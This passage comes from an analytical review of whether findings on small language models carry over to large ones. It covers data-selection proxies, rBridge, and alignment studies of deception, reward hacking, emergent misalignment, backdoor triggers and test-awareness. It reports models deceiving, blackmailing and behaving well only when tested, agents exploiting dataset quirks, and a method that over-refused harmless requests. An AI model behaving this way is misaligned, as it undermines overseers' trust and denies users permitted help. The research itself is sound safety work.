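Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the held-out text, and $H$ describes the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term measures how well the training data match the held-out text, and the second measures how much of the improvement is lost by taking too large a step. Suppose $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and $g^{\top}Hg$ is 4 for A and 1 for B. A lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.1 (0.080 versus 0.075), but B lowers it more at 0.2 (0.14 versus 0.12).

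Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 datasets and tuned the larger models separately for each one, as a company would before an expensive run. The rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones. The study included no model larger than 1 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the rankings hold at 10 or 100 billion.

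The same problem may affect the 80 percent result in DataDecide. DataDecide adjusted its settings to the size of the model but not to the dataset, so a dataset that needed unusual settings could have ranked lower than it deserved at both sizes.

### Predicting reasoning with rBridge

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2026) presents rBridge, a method designed to predict a large model's reasoning scores from a "proxy" model of at most 1 billion parameters. One of its main targets is mathematics, where the probability of the right answer did not help in DataDecide. Accuracy is a poor signal for models this small. On 500 MATH problems, the 1-billion-parameter model's scores were noisy and tended to fall during training, while larger models trained on the same text improved.

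A strong model first solves each benchmark problem, and the researchers keep its written reasoning without the final answer line. The proxy model then reads the problem and the reasoning, without having to solve anything itself, and the researchers record the probability it gives each token. This resembles ordinary pretraining, in which the model also predicts connected text. The proxy's loss on the reasoning was on average 74.7 percent lower than its loss on the benchmarks' own answers, which are often short or oddly formatted.

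The next step weights the tokens. For token $i$, the score is

$$s_i = -\log p_{\text{proxy}}(i)\cdot w_i$$

where $w_i$ comes from the strong model's own probability for that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the two models may split text into different tokens, the researchers spread the strong model's probabilities over single letters and average them within each of the proxy's tokens. The weights are meant to favour steps that matter to the solution over line breaks and stylistic choices. Confidence is an imperfect sign of relevance, though, since a strong model can be certain of a trivial word and unsure at a decisive step.

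Finally, Koh and colleagues fit a curve that converts the proxy's score into the large model's accuracy. They used models of 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters, saved every 250 billion tokens up to 3.75 trillion. The table shows averages over six tests of mathematics, science, common sense and coding. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy that the curve explains in the data used to fit it. The error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in points, on data left out of the fit.

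| Measure taken on the 1B proxy | 13B: $R^2$ | 13B: error | 32B: $R^2$ | 32B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 | 3.7 | 0.312 | 19.8 |
| Loss on the benchmark's answers | 0.485 | 5.2 | 0.488 | 3.3 |
| Loss on the strong model's reasoning | 0.867 | 1.46 | 0.820 | 1.54 |
| rBridge (with weights) | 0.874 | 1.38 | 0.826 | 1.48 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using the strong model's reasoning, and the weights add very little. rBridge on the 1-billion-parameter proxy also predicted better than accuracy did on proxies 7 to 13 times as large. It still worked when the 13-billion-parameter model underwent SFT before the test, with an $R^2$ of 0.846. The researchers did not test it on models trained with reinforcement learning.

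These correlations are easier to achieve than they may seem. Each point compares the small and large models after the same amount of training on the same text, and both generally improve as training continues. A measure that rises smoothly with training will therefore fit well, even if researchers couldn't use it to tell a good dataset from a bad one. Calculating the fit also requires scores from an already trained large model.

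The compute savings depend on the task. Once the curve exists, each further prediction needs only a 1-billion-parameter run, which takes about a thirty-second of the compute of a 32-billion-parameter run on the same text. The paper reports a larger saving from a separate experiment, which used proxies of 3.7 to 98 million parameters to rank the 25 DataDecide datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. There rBridge needed 100 to 733 times less compute than other measures to rank the datasets equally well. It picked the better dataset in up to 80.8 percent of pairs, but only on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because the harder reasoning tests were too noisy at that size.

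A more demanding test fitted a curve on one dataset and applied it to a second, using a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model. This reduces the compute needed for each new dataset by a factor of seven. rBridge predicted a score of 8.22 percent on GSM8K, and the larger model scored 8.26. It also ranked the two datasets correctly on all five benchmarks. But on CommonsenseQA it predicted 54.3 percent, and the larger model scored 44.6. Because the test included only one new dataset, it is unclear how common such large errors are.

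## Do alignment findings from small models hold in larger ones?

In one large study, training methods that reduced ten known alignment failures in small models also worked in models about two to five times larger. There is less evidence for larger differences in size, and it is less encouraging. At least one well-studied failure often doesn't appear in small models.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that RLHF lowered the general ability of their small models but not that of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They warned that alignment work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models". A team that tested only the small models would have concluded, too pessimistically, that alignment training always lowers ability. Results from small models can also be too optimistic, because a method may look better than it is or a failure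 may appear only in larger models.

### Fixes for ten alignment failures

A broad test of whether fixes carry over to larger models came from the Anthropic Fellows Program in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing methods and reading one another's results. For each method, the agents had about 30 minutes on one graphics card to train a target model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could not train on benchmark questions or on a stronger model's answers, so most methods used the target model's own outputs.

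The winning method for deception, for example, first collects the answers of Google's Gemma-2-2B to plain factual questions, then trains the model to give the same answers under pressure, such as when the user offers a tip for hearing what they want to hear. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict whatever the user adds. The method therefore also includes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so the model learns to correct the false ones and accept the true ones.

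Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the model's safety score before training, $s$ is its score afterwards, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, its geometric mean is 40 percent, while the ordinary average is 57. A method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero.

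The table shows the gap the winning method closed in each small model, and the larger model on which the researchers then tried a leading method.

| Failure | Small model | Gap closed | Larger model | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
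| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |

For all ten failures, the method also improved the larger model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers had used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which slightly biases the result in the method's favour. Petri, an audit in which another AI model talks to the trained one and tries to provoke the failure, is a cleaner test because the researchers didn't use it to make that choice. The larger models generally did better on Petri after training than before.

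The increases in size are modest. Six of the ten larger models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and only the four tests on Phi-4 14B use a model in the size range where Bai and colleagues saw the effect of RLHF reverse. Four of the pairs also switch to a different model family, which is good evidence that the methods aren't limited to one family but makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

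Results depended on the choice of test as well as the size of the model. A fix that works on one test can fail on another, even on the same small model. When the agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On three others it closed 69, 2 and −12 percent, so it made the model worse on the last. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, methods that did well on one benchmark brought almost no average improvement on the others.

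### What the capability check could detect

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the target model's general ability. They measured general ability with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions about their form. A method failed only if its entire 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests lay below the untrained model's.

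That rule can miss fairly large losses. Suppose a model obeys 75 percent of the IFEval prompts before training. With 200 prompts, the interval extends about 6 points on either side of each score, so the score can fall by almost 12 points before the two intervals stop overlapping. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

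All ten winning methods passed, but IFEval scores fell with every one of them, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for the methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. GSM8K scores fell by 10 points with the method for reward hacking and by 5 with the method for social bias. MMLU scores held steady or rose with eight of the ten methods.

No single drop was statistically clear, but together they point to a real loss. If the methods had no effect on instruction following and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent runs would all show a drop about once in a thousand times. The runs aren't fully independent, because they share test prompts and some share a starting model, so ten drops by chance are more likely than that. An equivalence test, like the one Yuan used to study DPO, would have set a stricter standard.

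### Searches on large models

Chen and colleagues also had agents work directly on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. These runs tested whether agents can find fixes for a large model, rather than whether a small model's fix carries over. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, with eight graphics cards per agent. They tried to reduce ten failures at once, a somewhat different list that included emotional reliance on the model and help with self-harm.

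The researchers scored these runs with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The best acceptable method lowered the average rating from 6.20 to 4.92 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the 72-billion one. Refusing more requests would have lowered the ratings further. The highest-scoring method for the 32-billion model reached 48 on a combined scale of 0 to 100, compared with 22 for the best acceptable method. The researchers rejected the higher-scoring method because the model refused too many harmless requests.

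In a third run, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already learned from some alignment data, and the audit covered only ten failures. Like the other two runs, this one shows that a cheap search can work on a large model, but not that developers could have done the search on a small one.

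### Training on documents about AI

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would persist after long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which most current reasoning models undergo. OpenAI has tested this for a different alignment method, which trains a model on documents about how AI systems behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on many descriptions of dangerous AI would come to behave like the AI it had read about. They pretrained smaller models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour noticeably more common, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

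In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. One copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, in which an AI chooses the aligned action. A second was trained on the same number in which an AI chooses the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning. None had safety training, which might have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

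After reasoning training, the documents still affected answers to questions that closely resembled them. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. But the gap was smaller than the roughly 15 points OpenAI cites from the original work, and it was smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook.

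More realistic tests showed no consistent gap. The two copies trained on documents about alignment scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the copy trained on aligned documents was less likely to blackmail someone but scored worse on concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well on every chat test as the third, which was trained without them, so training on any documents about alignment may have helped more than having the AI in them behave well. All three copies had about the same average score on tests where they acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating.

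This comparison can't show that size caused the effect to fade, because OpenAI added the documents only in midtraining, used a different kind of post-training and measured behaviour with different tests from Tice and colleagues. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train a 7-billion-parameter model and a much larger one on the same documents, then give both the same reasoning training and the same tests.

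### Weak teachers and strong students

Small models also stand in for people in research on how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a weak model labels examples, and a stronger one trains on those labels, mistakes included. The result is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

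$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On 22 sets of language questions, this typically closed about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. It closed nearly 80 percent when an added training term encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions, even when they differed from the weaker model's labels. The approach worked poorly for training reward models, the task closest to real alignment training. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would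 probably work badly for models much more capable than people.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve such methods on small models and then apply them to a commercial one. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model. Two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on chat data. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent.

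The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, neither of which they had worked on. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

That result is weak evidence against transfer, because Anthropic tried only one method and scored it in a simple way. But it also found that the agents tended to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they had, and it recommended testing ideas on several datasets during the search. Chen and colleagues later scored every method on several benchmarks, which may be one reason their methods transferred better. The differences in model size they tested were also probably much smaller than the difference between a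 4-billion-parameter model and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Some failures are easier to produce in large models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract any damage from fine-tuning itself. Both versions then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about how the speaker would respond to a betrayal. Another AI model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code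 version scored in each of two training runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven other models | 4B to 120B | not significant | not significant |

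Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Across all the models tested and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and loss of alignment was 0.67, mostly because of the largest models. A developer who tested insecure code only on a model of 4 or 8 billion parameters would have seen no sign of misalignment.

The training data can change that conclusion. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became significantly more misaligned, though the larger ones still changed more (a correlation of 0.90). Part of this effect is unsurprising, because the test and the medical examples both concern safety and harm. Truthfulness is a better sign of whether the training had broader effects, and it fell in only seven of the 12 models.

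Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical fine-tuning led Qwen3-32B to give misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 percent for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on insecure code had no such effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six fine-tuned models with 8 or 9 billion parameters became significantly misaligned. It was trained on risky financial advice, and 18 percent of its answers were misaligned (plus or minus 8 points). All six models were also trained on ordinary chat data, which suppressed the effect, according to the paper.

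Among smaller models, the link between size and misalignment is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It found less misalignment in the larger models, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Differences in measurement make such results hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. This rate also depends on the questions, the judge and the cutoff for a bad answer, and it can count a loss of ability as misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor features of the training data mattered too. A few good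 examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

Training length also matters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs with insecure code, the affected models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before they became measurably misaligned. The model size at which a study first detects misalignment may therefore depend on how long training continues after the model has learned the task.

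### The case for small-scale research

Researchers can test many more ideas on small models than on large ones. According to the "omniscaling" argument, a good alignment idea should work at every size, so researchers should try it first on something tiny, such as a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and drop it if it fails there. One graphics card can train 256 such networks in 15 seconds.

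Using small models to study alignment has had some success. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from another model's outputs, even when those outputs, such as strings of numbers, seem unrelated to the preference. Researchers found the effect in large language models, then reproduced it in small digit classifiers, which suggests it is a general property of neural networks.

Supporters of omniscaling accept that its central assumption is false, because language models rely on structure in text that pictures of digits don't have. They defend it as a useful habit for choosing projects. Following it strictly would also mean rejecting some good methods. For example, RLHF reduced the general ability of Anthropic's small models, so a team following omniscaling might have abandoned RLHF before trying it at 13 billion parameters.

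To make small-scale research more relevant to the largest models, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that governments require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a small analogue within one to three months. The analogue would have 0.5 to 5 percent of the larger model's parameters, train on the same data and learn from the larger model's outputs. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on it, and the laboratory could then apply them to the full model. *Position* estimates that an analogue with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

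The proposal's most direct evidence comes from experiments that steer models' activations. In one, researchers trained models to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared. A steering vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, adapted to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, cut the trigger's success rate from about 100 percent to below 5 percent. In another experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in a Llama model with 8 billion. The larger models in these experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, but the proposal depends on methods carrying over to models 20 to 200 times larger.

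Upadhyay and colleagues also overstate the weak-to-strong results. They write that GPT-4 recovered over 90 percent of its performance on benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA when trained on the outputs of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Burns and colleagues report that the stronger model recovered about half of the gap between teacher and ceiling on language tasks, or nearly 80 percent with the added training term. Results for reward models were much poorer. Their teacher was a model of similar ability to GPT-2, built in the same way as GPT-4, rather than GPT-2 itself.

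It is also easier to reach a given share of the ceiling's performance than to recover the same share of the gap. In the earlier example, a student that scores 75 percent has recovered only half the gap but has reached 83 percent of the ceiling's score. Even if reported correctly, the result would support the proposal only indirectly, because Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak one's labels, while the proposal depends on safety methods developed on a small model working on a large one.

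Some failures may also require abilities that small models don't have. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model could behave in ways its analogue never does. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only failures and models for which every starting safety score was above 5 percent, because a lower score might mean that the model couldn't do the task at all. They also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, which a half-hour training run scored on fixed benchmarks is unlikely to reveal.

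One such ability is recognizing a test. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests, and a method that seems to make it honest might be teaching it to spot them. In their runs on the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, Chen and colleagues rated signs of this awareness from 1 (none) to 10. Before training, the two models averaged 1.000 and 1.002, so they almost never showed signs of it, even though they are far larger than the models in most small-scale research.
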